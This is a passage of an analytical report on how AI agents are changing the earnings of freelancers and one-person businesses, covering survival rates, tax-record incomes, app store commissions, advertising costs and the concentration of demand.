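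Music has had the largest influx of AI-made work relative to the effect on income. The streaming service Deezer receives about 75,000 AI-made songs a day, or 44% of uploads, according to PulseAugur's *AI-generated content floods Amazon e-books and music platforms*, an AI-written summary. Yet the distribution of royalties among successful artists on Spotify hardly changed over the two years when most of this music arrived. The 2023 royalty figures come from AP's *Spotify paid $9 billion in royalties in 2023* (2024).

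| Spotify | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid out | $9 billion | $11 billion | +22% |
| Artists generating over $1 million | 1,250 | 1,500 | +20% |
| Artists generating over $100,000 | 11,600 | 13,800 | +19% |
| Artists generating over $10,000 | 66,000 | about 79,000 (estimated) | +19% |

The estimate in the last row assumes that earnings follow a power law between the artists above $100,000 and the one in 100,000th place. Every group grew about as fast as the total, so money didn't shift toward higher- or lower-ranked artists. Uploading a song doesn't bring it listeners, and most AI songs probably have very few. The figures can't show what happened to the many artists who make less than $10,000.

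### Can agents make a freelancer's work scalable?

In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, Mostafizur Rahman says that a logo used to take three to five days, but AI can now make one in 15 minutes or less. If the best designers can produce that much more, they could take clients from everyone else, as the best apps take users from other apps.

How far they could go depends on how much of the work still needs the designer. Suppose a freelance designer spends ten hours on each project, eight on production and two talking to the client, and so finishes four projects in a 40-hour week. If agents take over production and the designer spends one hour instructing them and checking the result, each project takes three hours and the designer can finish about 13 a week. A market that needs 400 projects a week would then need about 30 designers instead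 of 100.

The best freelancer's share of that market could rise from 1% to about 3%, which would hurt the 70 freelancers who were no longer needed. Income would still be far less concentrated than in an app store, because each freelancer has limited hours. Checking an agent's work may well take longer than an hour, since even the best agents fail to produce acceptable work on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

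The growth of large contracts on Upwork and the higher pay for complex AI work are evidence that some freelancers, whom Upwork calls "AI Orchestrators", already work this way. Upwork's figures also show that demand for AI-assisted creative work grew enough to keep more freelancers in work, at lower pay per job, but they don't show how many people shared the extra contracts.

The evidence against a superstar effect is stronger, at least so far. Siddiq and Zhang found that the lead of freelancers with strong profiles was shrinking in work exposed to AI, and faster in the latest year. If agents let the best freelancers serve everyone, those freelancers should be winning a growing share of contracts. Weaker freelancers can use agents too, and so can clients. A client who can make a logo in 15 minutes doesn't need to hire a designer, whether a star or a cheap one. Thirteen of the 30 freelancers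 in Bangladesh used AI and said that it was replacing human work.

Freelancers' skills may also stop growing. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who need work immediately learn whatever sells now instead of building deep expertise. If that is right, fewer people will have the judgment to direct agents well, and those who already have it could charge more. This is a prediction, and any effect on earnings would take years to appear.

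More immediately, AI agents have started to hire people. In August 2026 Upwork launched a connection that lets agents draft job posts and search for freelancers. Spending on work that began this way more than doubled between September and October, though Upwork didn't disclose the starting amount. Stanton and Thomas found that human buyers consider about 18 applicants, which protects similar freelancers from competing with each other. An agent can read every application. If agents look for the best reviews, the top freelancers will be fully booked first and the rest of the work will go to others. If they look for the cheapest acceptable offer, the profits that Stanton and Thomas measured will shrink for nearly everyone.

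## How long do one-person businesses last, and what do their owners take home?

Most of the earnings figures so far leave out people who had quit selling before the data was collected, and it is often unclear whether those who continued earned enough to live on. US government records help with both problems, but they track businesses with employees much better than solo ones.

### Survival among businesses with employees

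The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracks how many of each year's new business locations stay open. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis by an online loan marketplace, uses data up to March 2025. Sherwood News (2025) gives approximate rates for 20 and 30 years. The yearly closure rates below are calculated from these figures.

| Age of business | Still open | Closures per year since the previous row |
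|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77.9% | 22% |
| 5 years | 51.4% | 10% |
| 10 years | 34.7% | 8% |
| 20 years | about 20% | 5% |
| 30 years | about 13% | 4% |

Each row covers a different group of businesses, so the last column is approximate. But the risk of closing clearly falls with age, probably because the weakest businesses close first.

The first-year closure rate has risen slightly, from 20.4% for businesses born in March 2013, according to BLS, to 21.5% in the second most recent year of data and 22.1% in the most recent. The *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) also puts first-year survival slightly below its level before the pandemic. The rise is too small to draw much of a conclusion about AI. Five-year survival has hardly changed from the 51.6% that Axios (2025) reported for March 2024.

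Businesses in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, close fastest. LendingTree finds that 28.4% close in their first year and 54.3% within five. In accommodation and food, only 14.7% of new businesses close in their first year, although restaurants have a worse reputation. Matt Schulz, LendingTree's consumer finance analyst, says that information businesses are cheap to start, so they face a lot of competition. Low entry costs may also make it easier to leave, because an owner with no lease or expensive equipment loses little by stopping.

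Fairlie notes that the BLS figures cover only businesses with employees, so they leave out a translator working alone or the owner of an app with no payroll. The figures also count locations rather than companies, so a new branch of a chain counts as a new business, although Fairlie says survival rates for locations and companies have historically been very similar.

### Solo businesses stop more often

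*Business owners and the self-employed* (Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues, 2025) links the tax records of nonemployer businesses from one year to the next. About 85% of these businesses are sole proprietorships, each owned by one person who hasn't set up a company. Of the sole proprietors operating in 2018, 36.4% had closed or gone inactive by 2019. The rate was 26.1% for sole proprietors with an Employer Identification Number, 20.3% for S corporations (companies whose profits go straight onto their owners' tax returns) and 12.5% for partnerships. Overall, roughly a third of nonemployer businesses closed or went inactive within the year.

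One-person businesses do even worse against employers than these figures suggest, because the 22.1% covers only new employers, which are the most likely to close, while Goetz and colleagues include one-person businesses of every age. A business that faced a 36.4% risk every year would have about a 10% chance of lasting five years. This is a rough estimate because the risk probably falls as one-person businesses age, too, and some inactive ones start up again after a year off.

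People whose only earnings come from self-employment also have less stable work than employees. Of the people in this group in 2018, 73.5% were still in it in 2019, and 16.5% had no paid work. Of people with wages in 2018, 90% still had them a year later.

### Lasting without earning

Suppose a bakery and a newsletter both make too little money. The bakery owes wages and rent every month, so it runs out of cash and closes. The newsletter takes in $1,500 a year, costs $500 to run, and takes 200 hours of its owner's time. The owner makes only $5 an hour from it but has a salary elsewhere, so nothing forces the newsletter to close. The Census Bureau counts nearly any business with at least $1,000 in receipts, so the newsletter would appear in its nonemployer figures year after year.

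Many owners could do this. Goetz and colleagues find that the owner also earns a wage in 52.8% of "ownership jobs", each of which pairs one owner with one business. An app can last even longer than a newsletter, because it may stay on sale long after its owner stops updating it. The owners of many solo launches on Product Hunt seem to have stopped updating them.

During the 2008–09 recession, many owners carried on for less money. According to NBER's *The Earnings of Self-Employed Workers* (2025), a summary of a study of tax records, self-employed incomes fell by 50% in a year in real estate and by 33% in construction, but people in these industries did not leave self-employment any faster than before.

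Survival rates therefore overstate how many owners succeed. Counting every closure as a failure is also misleading, though less seriously, because some owners stop when they find a better job. Goetz and colleagues find that businesses are more likely to close when the owner also earns a wage, and for many of these people closing may mean little more than no longer working in the evenings.

### What the Census figures show

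The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) counted 30.4 million nonemployer businesses in 2023, with $1.8 trillion in receipts, or about $59,000 each before expenses. *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) reports that the number of these businesses has grown by an average of 2.7% a year since 2012, compared with 1.1% for employer businesses. Their receipts grew slightly more slowly than the economy in 2023 and were equivalent to 6.4% of GDP. Taxi and limousine services, the category that includes Uber drivers, accounted for about a fifth of that year's increase in the number of businesses. Driving therefore contributed a lot to the growth up to 2023, and AI agents had little part in it.

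Average receipts vary widely between industries. The table uses 2022 figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statistics Shed Light on Self-Employment by Sector and State* (2025).

| Sector | Businesses | Receipts | Mean receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 3.1 million | $344.7 billion | $110,000 |
| Construction | 2.9 million | $238.0 billion | $83,000 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4.0 million | $229.4 billion | $57,000 |
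| All nonemployers | 29.8 million | $1.7 trillion | $57,000 |

Real estate accounts for about a tenth of one-person businesses but a fifth of all their receipts. Some of that money is rent, which reflects the owner's property more than the owner's work.

The Census Bureau sorts nonemployers into 11 classes by receipts, from under $5,000 to over $5 million. In 2022, 963 businesses were in the top class, or about one in 31,000. Of these, 542 were in finance and insurance and 322 in arts, entertainment and recreation. None were in the information sector, where a solo software company would normally be classified.

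The mean of $57,000 and the one business in 31,000 above $5 million are enough for a rough estimate of how receipts are distributed. If receipts are log-normal, the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is about 1.3, the median business takes in about $23,000 a year, and the top 1% take in about 16% of the total. A little over a quarter take in at least $50,000, the revenue that the owner in the earlier example needed to make a living. The true median is probably lower and the top 1%'s share higher, because the Bureau's method removes some of the largest businesses.

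The U.S. Census Bureau's count of businesses without employees leaves out any business whose receipts are above a maximum for its industry, on the assumption that it must have staff. The bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* explains that the maximum is higher for industries such as investment and entertainment, where one person can plausibly take in millions, than for restaurants. This may be why finance and the arts have nearly all the counted businesses with receipts above $5 million. The count could miss a solo software company with $6 million in revenue.

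The Bureau reset these limits as part of its 2022 change in counting method, to make the count more precise. Between 2021 and 2022, total receipts rose from $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion and mean receipts rose by about 8%. Some of that was inflation, and the new limits may also have affected the totals. The limits are also meant to remove companies that lease all their staff from another firm and so have no payroll of their own, though the Bureau may still count such a company as a nonemployer if its receipts are below the limit. When the Bureau previously changed the limits, for 2009, it published a revised table for 2008 to show the effect. On its methodology page, the Bureau lists no such table for 2022 and advises against treating the figures as a continuous series.

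### What tax records show about income

The best source on owners' take-home income, as opposed to receipts, is *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024), the study that NBER summarises. It uses US tax and Social Security records for 2000 to 2015, which include the very high incomes that household surveys often cut off. Its measure of self-employment income is mainly profit, plus any wages that owners pay themselves from their own S corporations.

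Researchers compared people who had been self-employed for at least 12 of the 16 years studied with employees of the same gender, education, skills and other characteristics. About 57% of the self-employed earned less than comparable employees. They received 16% of the self-employed people's total income, while the other 43% received 84%. On average, someone in the better-off group earned about seven times as much as someone in the worse-off group.

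All of these people had stayed in business, more than half of them for at least 12 years while earning less than they probably could have in a job. This is strong evidence that a business can survive without being a financial success.

Some sole proprietors earned more than they told the tax authority. In an earlier version of the study, Bhandari and colleagues adjusted sole proprietors' incomes for underreporting. The share earning less than their peers fell from 57% to 37%, and that group's share of income fell from 16% to 10%. The true share who lose out by working for themselves may therefore be closer to a third than to a half, but with or without the adjustment, most of the income goes to those who earn at least as much as their peers.

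Average earnings look much better. At 25, people who try self-employment earn about the same as those who stay in paid jobs. By 55, they earn an average of $134,000 a year, compared with $79,000 for employees, in 2012 dollars. Self-employment doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who become self-employed already had higher wages than similar people. Their income also varies about 2.5 times as much from year to year as employees' income. Horwich (2025), in *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, adds that people making more than $100,000 a year receive 80% of all self-employment income.

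These figures are probably too high for solo owners. The study includes owners with staff, and professional services and health care account for much of the income at the top, so some of the high earners are likely to be doctors and lawyers who employ others. It also leaves out anyone whose self-employment profit or loss was under $5,000 that year, which would exclude the newsletter owner and many like them. The data end before AI tools arrived, so they can't show how agents have affected inequality.

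### Gusto's survivors

Gusto's *Solopreneurs Thrive with Strong Salaries and Staying Power* gives a more positive picture, based on the payroll company's own records of nearly 25,000 businesses. The average owner's pay rises from $41,000 in the first year to $87,000 in the fifth, 25% more than similar employees earn. Revenue rises from $294,000 to over $500,000.

Gusto included only businesses that stayed active for at least five years, so even the $41,000 is the first-year pay of people who were still in business four years later. Owners also had to have paid themselves in at least 75% of the months they were on Gusto, which excludes those who often had no money to pay themselves. Gusto says that a 50% rule gave much the same results. Businesses that use payroll software are also better established than most, with first-year revenue about five times the Census Bureau's mean for all nonemployers.

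Suppose 100 people start solo businesses and 51 of the businesses last five years, the survival rate for businesses with employees. If those 51 owners each pay themselves $87,000 and the other 49 businesses pay nothing, the average is about $44,000. That is 36% less than the $69,000 Gusto's comparable employees earn, whereas the 51 owners alone earn 25% more. The average isn't an estimate of what all 100 people earn, because those who closed their businesses have presumably found other work. Since solo businesses close faster than businesses with employees, the real shortfall could be larger.

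In the information sector, the owners in Gusto's data are often software developers or technology consultants. Their revenue starts at about $130,000 and passes $700,000 by the fifth year, the fastest growth of any industry. In the BLS data, more than half of the new employers in the same sector have closed by then. The two sources cover different businesses, but the superstar effect would produce both large gains for survivors and frequent closures.

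### Failing costs less money, but not much less time

Huxiu's *跟风“一人公司”* (2026), a Chinese business news article about the fashion for one-person companies, describes how little time it can now take to build a product that fails. Chen Hao, a product manager in Hangzhou, took a redundancy package and built four products in two months, including a copy of a popular mini-game and a personality test that followed a trend. A website demo that used to take Chen a month now takes two hours. None of the four products found users, partly because Chen did nothing to promote them.

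Chen left a job that paid 30,000 yuan a month (about $4,200), at least 60 times the 400 to 500 yuan (about $60) that Chen now spends each month on AI tools. The business has taken in just over 2,000 yuan in total. The article also describes a software architect in Chengdu who spends 150 yuan a month on AI and works nine to ten hours a day, six days a week. After about five months, the architect had launched two products, which had no users, and was working on a third.

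Another founder in the article, who trained corporate staff for ten years, has come across 50 to 60 AI-run solo businesses. By this founder's count, about 20% make a living, under 10% match what the owner used to earn as an employee, and seven or eight owners are preparing to return to employment. These figures come from one person's acquaintances, not a survey. The founder also believes that the few who succeed would have succeeded without AI.

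Cheap tools also speed up copying. Suppose a product brings in $2,000 a month until rivals offer the same thing for almost nothing. The owner makes $24,000 if copying it takes them a year, but only $4,000 if it takes two months. A product that depends on trust or exclusive data would hold out longer, but Chen's mini-game was unlikely to, because it began as a copy itself.

### Trying again

If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts don't affect each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

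$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Let p be 5%, close to the share of new subscription apps that reach $10,000 a month within two years. Suppose an attempt used to take 200 hours of building and 100 hours of looking for customers, and agents cut the building to 20 hours but don't shorten the search for customers. An attempt then takes 120 hours instead of 300. The last column values the owner's time at $40 an hour.

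| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Hours without agents | Hours with agents | Unpaid time with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 300 | 120 | $4,800 |
| 5 | 23% | 1,500 | 600 | $24,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 3,000 | 1,200 | $48,000 |
| 20 | 64% | 6,000 | 2,400 | $96,000 |
| 45 | 90% | 13,500 | 5,400 | $216,000 |

Someone who works ten hours a week in the evenings would need more than two years to make ten attempts, and would still have a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether those hours had another use. An employee who would otherwise have watched television loses much less than $48,000.

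Without agents, a success takes 6,000 hours on average (300 divided by 5%). With agents, it takes 2,400 (120 divided by 5%) if the odds stay the same. The odds will probably fall, because everyone else is making more attempts too. If they fall to 2%, the average is back to 6,000 hours and agents no longer save the owner any time. The share of new iPhone apps that got at least ten ratings fell by about a third during 2025. A fall of that size would take the 5% to about 3.3% and the average to 3,600 hours, still well below 6,000. If the odds kept falling by a third each year, the saving would be gone a little over a year after that first fall.

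Owners also differ in ability, which makes persistence less rewarding than the formula suggests. Suppose that one owner in five has a 21% chance of success with each product and the other four have a 1% chance, so the average is still 5%. After ten attempts each, only about 26% of owners would have had a success, instead of 40%, because the able owners would have had several. Among 100 owners there would be about 50 successful products, and the 20 able owners would have made 42 of them. In the data from Goetz and colleagues, about a third of ownership jobs already belong to someone with more than one active business.

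Owners can also learn about their own ability from their failures. In this example, someone who has failed ten times is almost certainly in the less able four-fifths, so their eleventh product has about a 1.5% chance of success. At that rate, a success would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work.

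## How much of the gain goes to platforms, AI companies and customers?

A solo owner who sells an app shares the revenue with the store that lists it, the firm that handles payments, the companies that sell advertising and the suppliers of AI. If agents make the app cheaper to build, these companies and the customers could each end up with part of the saving.

### What the stores charge

Apple normally takes 30% of what people spend inside apps in the United States. The *App Store Small Business Program* cuts this to 15% for developers who are new to the store or whose apps brought them no more than $1 million in the previous year. The table gives the current rates for an owner below the $1 million limit. The European rates come from Apple (2026), the rates for US links from Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), and Google's rates from its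 *Service fees*.

| Store and market | Customer pays through the store | Customer pays another way |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, United States | 15% | 0% for now, through a link to the owner's website |
| Apple, European Union | 15% | 10% |
| Google, United States, UK and European Economic Area | 15% | 10% |
| Google, most other countries | 15% | – |

Recent cuts in app store fees have helped large sellers more than small ones. Since October 2026 Apple has charged larger sellers in the European Union 26%, while small ones still pay 15% if they use Apple's payment system. Google's standard rate on one-off purchases by new users has fallen from 30% to 25%, but Google still takes 15% of a seller's first $1 million a year through its own billing. In China, TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Chinese App Store Fees Without the EU Drama* (2026) reports cuts from 30% to 25% for standard sellers and from 15% to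 12% for small ones. A standard seller there now keeps 7% more from each sale than before, and a small one 3.5% more. Lower rates for small sellers offset a little of the leaders' advantage before these cuts, and now offset less.

Apple points out that more than 90% of the $1.4 trillion in sales that went through apps in 2025 carried no commission, according to Cult of Mac's *App Store tops $1.4 trillion as AI apps fuel record developer earnings* (2026). But $1.1 trillion of those sales were for physical goods and services such as groceries and travel. A solo owner's subscription sales fall within the $149 billion of digital sales, where the commission applies.

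### Taking payment elsewhere

The 0% rate in the United States comes from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In January 2024 Apple began letting US developers link to their own websites, but it charged 27% on purchases made through those links, or 12% for small developers. In April 2025 a judge banned the commission after ruling that Apple had wilfully disobeyed an earlier order. An appeals court agreed in December that Apple had disobeyed the order, but decided that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple has since proposed a commission of 15% for standard apps and 5% for small developers. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027, and Indie Tooling expects a ruling by the middle of that year.

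An owner who takes payment on a website also has to pay a card processor. Stripe's long-standing US rate is 2.9% plus 30 cents, and the 30 cents is a large share of the price when the product is cheap.

| Price | Apple's 15% | Card fee only (the rule now) | Card fee plus Apple's proposed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.30 | $0.36 | $0.46 |
| $8 | $1.20 | $0.53 | $0.93 |
| $50 | $7.50 | $1.75 | $4.25 |

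If paying on the web avoids a share d of the price in commission, the owner saves money only on prices above

$$\frac{0.30}{d-0.029}$$

Using an outside payment processor saves a developer money only on purchases above about $2.50 under the present US rule and $4.20 under Apple's proposal. On Google's store the threshold is about $14, because going elsewhere avoids only the 5% billing fee. By the same formula, Apple's old 12% rate for small developers was nearly useless, since it saved them money only on purchases above $300.

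Even these figures make selling on the web look better than it is, because some customers give up when they have to leave the app, and the owner has to handle refunds and sales tax. Google's billing system handles taxes in more than 195 markets, according to Feng (2026) in *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*. In MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026), Apple argues that developers who bring in most of the store's revenue could link out profitably under its proposal. That is probably right, but we can infer little from it about whether the owner of a $3 app could do the same.

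### One month for a small app

Suppose an app has 500 subscribers who each pay $8 a month through Apple. It gets 1,000 new installs a month and buys about 420 of them with advertisements. That matches the worldwide average of 0.72 paid installs for every unpaid one, which the measurement company Adjust found (Rijo, 2026, *UK and Ireland app install costs gain 80% to $3.85*).

A tap on an Apple search ad cost $1.88 on average in the last quarter of 2025 (MobileAction, 2026), and 66.2% of taps lead to an install (SplitMetrics, *Apple Ads Cost*, 2026), so each install bought this way costs about $2.84. The $60 for the owner's AI tools is what Chen Hao, the product manager in Hangzhou, spends each month. The other two costs are assumptions.

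| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Sales | $4,000 |
| Apple's commission | –$600 |
| Advertising | –$1,190 |
| AI that the app uses to serve customers ($1 each) | –$500 |
| Hosting and accounting | –$100 |
| The owner's own AI tools | –$60 |
| Take-home income before tax | $1,550 |

If the owner buys all the advertising from Apple, Apple receives $1,790, more than the owner keeps. The owner makes about $39 an hour working 40 hours a month, or about $9 an hour working 40 hours a week.

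Advertising matters more than the commission for this owner. If every customer were American and paid on the web, the owner would save $334 a month under the present rule, which came from years of litigation. But an ordinary swing in advertising prices can cancel that saving. The cost of a tap on an ad rose from $1.26 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.88 in the fourth, which adds about $390 to the owner's bill.

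The account describes an owner who advertises as much as Adjust's clients do, many of which are large companies. A solo owner might buy no ads and grow slowly. A solo owner could also avoid the AI bill, because Apple lets small developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads use its server-based models for free. That would raise the take-home income in this account to $2,050 if the models were good enough, but it would also make the app harder to move off Apple's devices.

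### The price of being noticed

In *App Store search got a second ad*, the developer of Nihongo, a Japanese dictionary app, explains how much to bid for a tap on an ad. If a yearly subscriber is worth about $50 and one tap in a hundred produces a subscriber, the developer can profitably bid at most 50 cents per tap. The cost of building the app doesn't affect this limit, because that money is already spent.

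Cheaper building still affects the price because it adds bidders. Suppose the winner of each auction pays the runner-up's bid. If a tap is worth 50 cents to one dictionary app and 30 cents to its only rival, the winner pays 30 cents and keeps 20. Then agents help ten more people launch dictionaries, and a tap is worth at most 48 cents to any of them. The winner now pays 48 cents and keeps 2. The store gets 18 cents more per tap, even though no more people are looking for a dictionary than before.

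Ad auctions also pass savings on running costs to the platform. If agents answer support requests and make each subscriber worth $60 instead of $50, and one in 100 taps on an ad brings a subscriber, each tap is worth 10 cents more. When every bidder has the same agents, every bid rises by 10 cents and so does the price. An owner keeps the saving only if rivals don't have it, or if customers come through a channel that can't be auctioned, such as a friend's recommendation.

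This competition is hardest to avoid in search. Apple's *News and Updates* reports that 65% of App Store downloads start there. In March 2026, Apple went from one advertisement to two in its search results (SplitMetrics, 2026). Nihongo's developer, who gets almost all downloads from search, reports that downloads stayed the same after the change while advertising costs doubled. The second advertisement may have pushed the unpaid listings down, so that the developer now pays for people who would have found the app anyway. This is one app, but any owner who depends on search faces the same risk.

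Price data don't yet show that the surge in new apps has made advertising more expensive. According to MobileAction, a tap on an ad cost less in the second quarter of 2025 than in any quarter since 2020, even though app releases were rising fast, and the price at the end of 2025 was close to that at the end of 2024. Most new apps probably never advertise. Rijo's figures look worse for small owners. The ratio of paid to unpaid installs rose 26% in six months, and the cost of an install in the UK and Ireland rose 80%. But large games and AI companies bid for the same users and could account for much of these increases.

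Margins are thin enough that modest cost increases hurt. RevenueCat's paid apps earn $2.32 per install within two weeks, or $1.97 after a 15% commission. That just covered the price of an Apple install in the second quarter of 2025, about $1.90, but fell well short of the $2.84 price in the fourth quarter.

### When the AI supplier adds the same feature

Platform owners have long added features that small developers were selling. In 2002 Apple gave its Sherlock search tool much the same functions as Watson, a program that Karelia Software sold for the Mac, and developers still call the practice "sherlocking". An AI company can do it more easily, because it can copy a product that consists mostly of instructions to its model by adding little more than a new button.

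Jasper, which sold AI-written marketing copy and relied heavily on OpenAI's models, raised money at a $1.5 billion valuation in October 2022. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote marketing copy for free. Jasper cut staff the following summer, though by then it also faced plenty of other new rivals. In October 2023 OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users upload PDF files and ask questions about them, a service several small companies had been charging for.

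An AI company can take a founder's customers without targeting that founder. A person who already pays for a general assistant will drop an $8 app once the assistant does the job tolerably well. People are also using assistants much more, and Sensor Tower (2026) expects the time spent in generative AI apps to more than double this year. Solo founders who sell AI-native products are the most exposed, and they also earned the most on Stripe. An app is safer if it holds a customer's records or connects to equipment the assistant can't reach.

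AI suppliers have much less power over what they charge. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks in a coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later, a 39-fold fall. The same fall in the price of the app's AI would cut its cost in the monthly account from $500 to $13. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also hold prices down. An owner who needs only a moderately good model can rent one from any hosting company, so no AI company can charge much more than the hosting companies do for similar ability.

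Owners won't necessarily spend less on AI, because they may have to move to the newest model when their rivals do. If everyone's bill does fall, the saving, like the others, will probably go into lower prices for customers or higher bids for advertisements.

### Customers who build their own

Malo and colleagues argue that software sellers may soon have to compete with their own customers. A company that pays for a screen recorder may only need to capture, trim and share clips, so it could build a tool for those tasks without copying the whole product. It also knows exactly what its staff want. Building makes sense if the cost of making, checking, hosting and maintaining the tool, plus the expected cost of failures, is less than the cost of a subscription.

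Suppose a firm pays for a software subscription at $10 a month for each of ten employees, or $3,600 over three years. An employee whose time costs $40 an hour builds a replacement in 20 hours, for $800. If the replacement needs an hour of upkeep a month, it costs $2,240 over the three years, and the firm saves money. If it needs two hours a month, it costs $3,680, which is more than the subscription. At two and a half hours, upkeep alone costs $3,600, so the firm would save nothing even if an AI agent built the tool for free.

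Businesses with many users are the customers most likely to build their own version, because a single person paying $120 a year has much less reason to. These businesses have also been solo founders' best-paying customers.

Malo and colleagues have good evidence that building software has become easier. They looked for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Loom, and found 575 that passed an automated check. A third of these were created after coding agents arrived in February 2025. The count is an upper limit because the check relied partly on keywords. The most striking case is the Craft suite. In 12 days, its creators published 12 applications modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel, with 2.6 million lines of code. In their own plans, the creators rate the typical application about 50% ready for real work.

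The evidence that customers have stopped buying software is much weaker. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in mid-2026, 32% said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with agents. A large company buys hundreds of software products, so skipping one may mean little. Only 18.6% of the developers who build in-house tools told Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that they were replacing a paid supplier. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms make for themselves slipped from 14.0% to 13.3%.

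The investment figures could miss a real change because the government values in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the total doesn't rise when a team builds twice as much for the same salaries. The figures also end before the most capable agents arrived. Still, packaged software should not be gaining ground if firms were dropping suppliers in large numbers. For now, customers probably gain more by threatening to build their own software when they negotiate renewals than by cancelling. Malo and colleagues propose checking by 2028 whether the 18.6% has risen, which is a fair test.

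### Assistants that choose the product

AI systems increasingly choose which products people use. This could spread demand across more products, because an AI system can look through thousands of obscure ones that a person would never get to. But it could also keep recommending the same well-known products.

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) compares 1,351 packages, the free building blocks that programmers add to their own software, over 36 months. Each package was available in both of the programming languages Python and R. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, fully supported Python but not R. In October 2021, the number of people with access to Copilot jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000.

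Programmers tried more Python packages, with copies rising 2.6% and downloads 10.3% relative to R, and attention did not become more concentrated. But they increasingly chose the leading packages to build into their projects. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most projects relying on them gained more. The drop in variety was equivalent to losing about 28 of 961 equally popular packages.

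Batikas also asked models similar to Copilot to complete real lines of code, and they suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often as others. The models showed the same preference in R, where Copilot wasn't yet available and the leading packages didn't gain. A second comparison, between the languages Rust and Haskell, gave a similar result.

A loss of 28 packages in 961 is small, about 3%. Python was also at the centre of the machine learning boom, which may have drawn its users towards the same few packages regardless of Copilot. A check on the year before Copilot's expansion found no such trend, but it can't rule out one that began later. But Copilot only made suggestions, which a programmer had to accept. An agent that writes the whole program picks the packages itself, so Batikas regards the 3% as a minimum.

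The decision to build a package into a project resembles a customer's decision to subscribe to a solo owner's app. Someone who only tries the app for five minutes pays nothing. If assistants lead people to try a wider range of products but subscribe to a narrower one, small products will get more visitors and established products will get more of the money.

Shopping agents show some of the same tendencies. In 2025 Omar Besbes of Columbia University and colleagues had AI models buy from a mock online shop while randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models favoured products in the top row and those the shop endorsed, and were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. In some cases their purchases were concentrated on a few products. But different models favoured different products, and small changes to a product's description could increase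 its sales substantially. Demand should therefore be spread more widely if people use several assistants than if one dominates. Owners might also save money on advertising but spend it on descriptions written for machines.

Being chosen doesn't guarantee an income either, as Tailwind's falling revenue shows. In the model by Koren and colleagues, open-source authors lose out because ordinary users rely on agents. If professional programmers were the only people using agents, there would be more and better projects, because agents would lower authors' costs without cutting them off from their audience. Once everyone uses agents, authors would need to earn nearly as much per user as they do now to keep open-source software at its present scale.

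### Concentrated suppliers and scattered owners

Income could be spread evenly among solo owners even if a few large firms supply them all. If 1,000 owners each had the monthly account above, their incomes would be perfectly equal (a Gini coefficient of 0), but Apple would receive more than all of them combined. It is also possible for dozens of stores and AI companies to compete in a market where one app takes nearly all the income.

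Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects a few firms to dominate the supply of AI, because a model costs a great deal to develop and little to copy, and a firm with more users gets more data to improve it. The 39-fold fall in price is evidence that these firms compete hard for now, which they can do even if there are few of them. Apple and Google are in a stronger position, since a business owner who dislikes their terms can't reach most phone users without them. Courts and regulators had to force many of their recent concessions.

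Suppliers' charges can also change how income is distributed among owners. A flat 15% commission doesn't affect their relative incomes, but fixed costs widen the gap. If both pay the commission and $160 in fixed costs, an owner with $50,000 in monthly sales keeps about 160 times as much as one with $500, despite selling only 100 times as much. Advertising widens the gap further, since the owner who earns most from each customer can outbid everyone else.

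Customers may gain the most. Suppose competition from rivals that were cheap to build forces the owner of an app with 500 subscribers to cut the price from $20 a month to $8. The owner's monthly sales fall from $10,000 to $4,000, and the subscribers save $12 each, or $6,000 in total. Business income records would not include that gain. It is also spread more evenly than the profits in the market, because each subscriber saves the same amount. But losing $6,000 a month could force an owner who lives on the app's income to close the business.

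## What distribution of income should we expect under different assumptions?

Three numbers are enough for a rough forecast of what solo owners will earn: how many there are, how much they take home in total, and how unequally they share it. US tax returns give all three. *Sole Proprietorship Returns, Tax Year 2022* (Dungan and Snyder, 2025) counts 31.0 million people who reported running a business in their own name, with a combined profit of $410.7 billion. That is about $13,300 each, far below the Census Bureau's average of $57,000 before expenses.

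Sole proprietors match solo owners only roughly. Some of them have employees, and solo owners who have set up corporations file different returns.

### How unequal solo incomes are now

Dungan and Snyder report that 88.7% of these owners had receipts of $100,000 or less, and that this group earned only 30.1% of the profit. If profits are log-normal, those two percentages determine the spread, s. Write F for the group's share of owners and L for its share of profit. Then

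$$s = \Phi^{-1}(F) - \Phi^{-1}(L)$$

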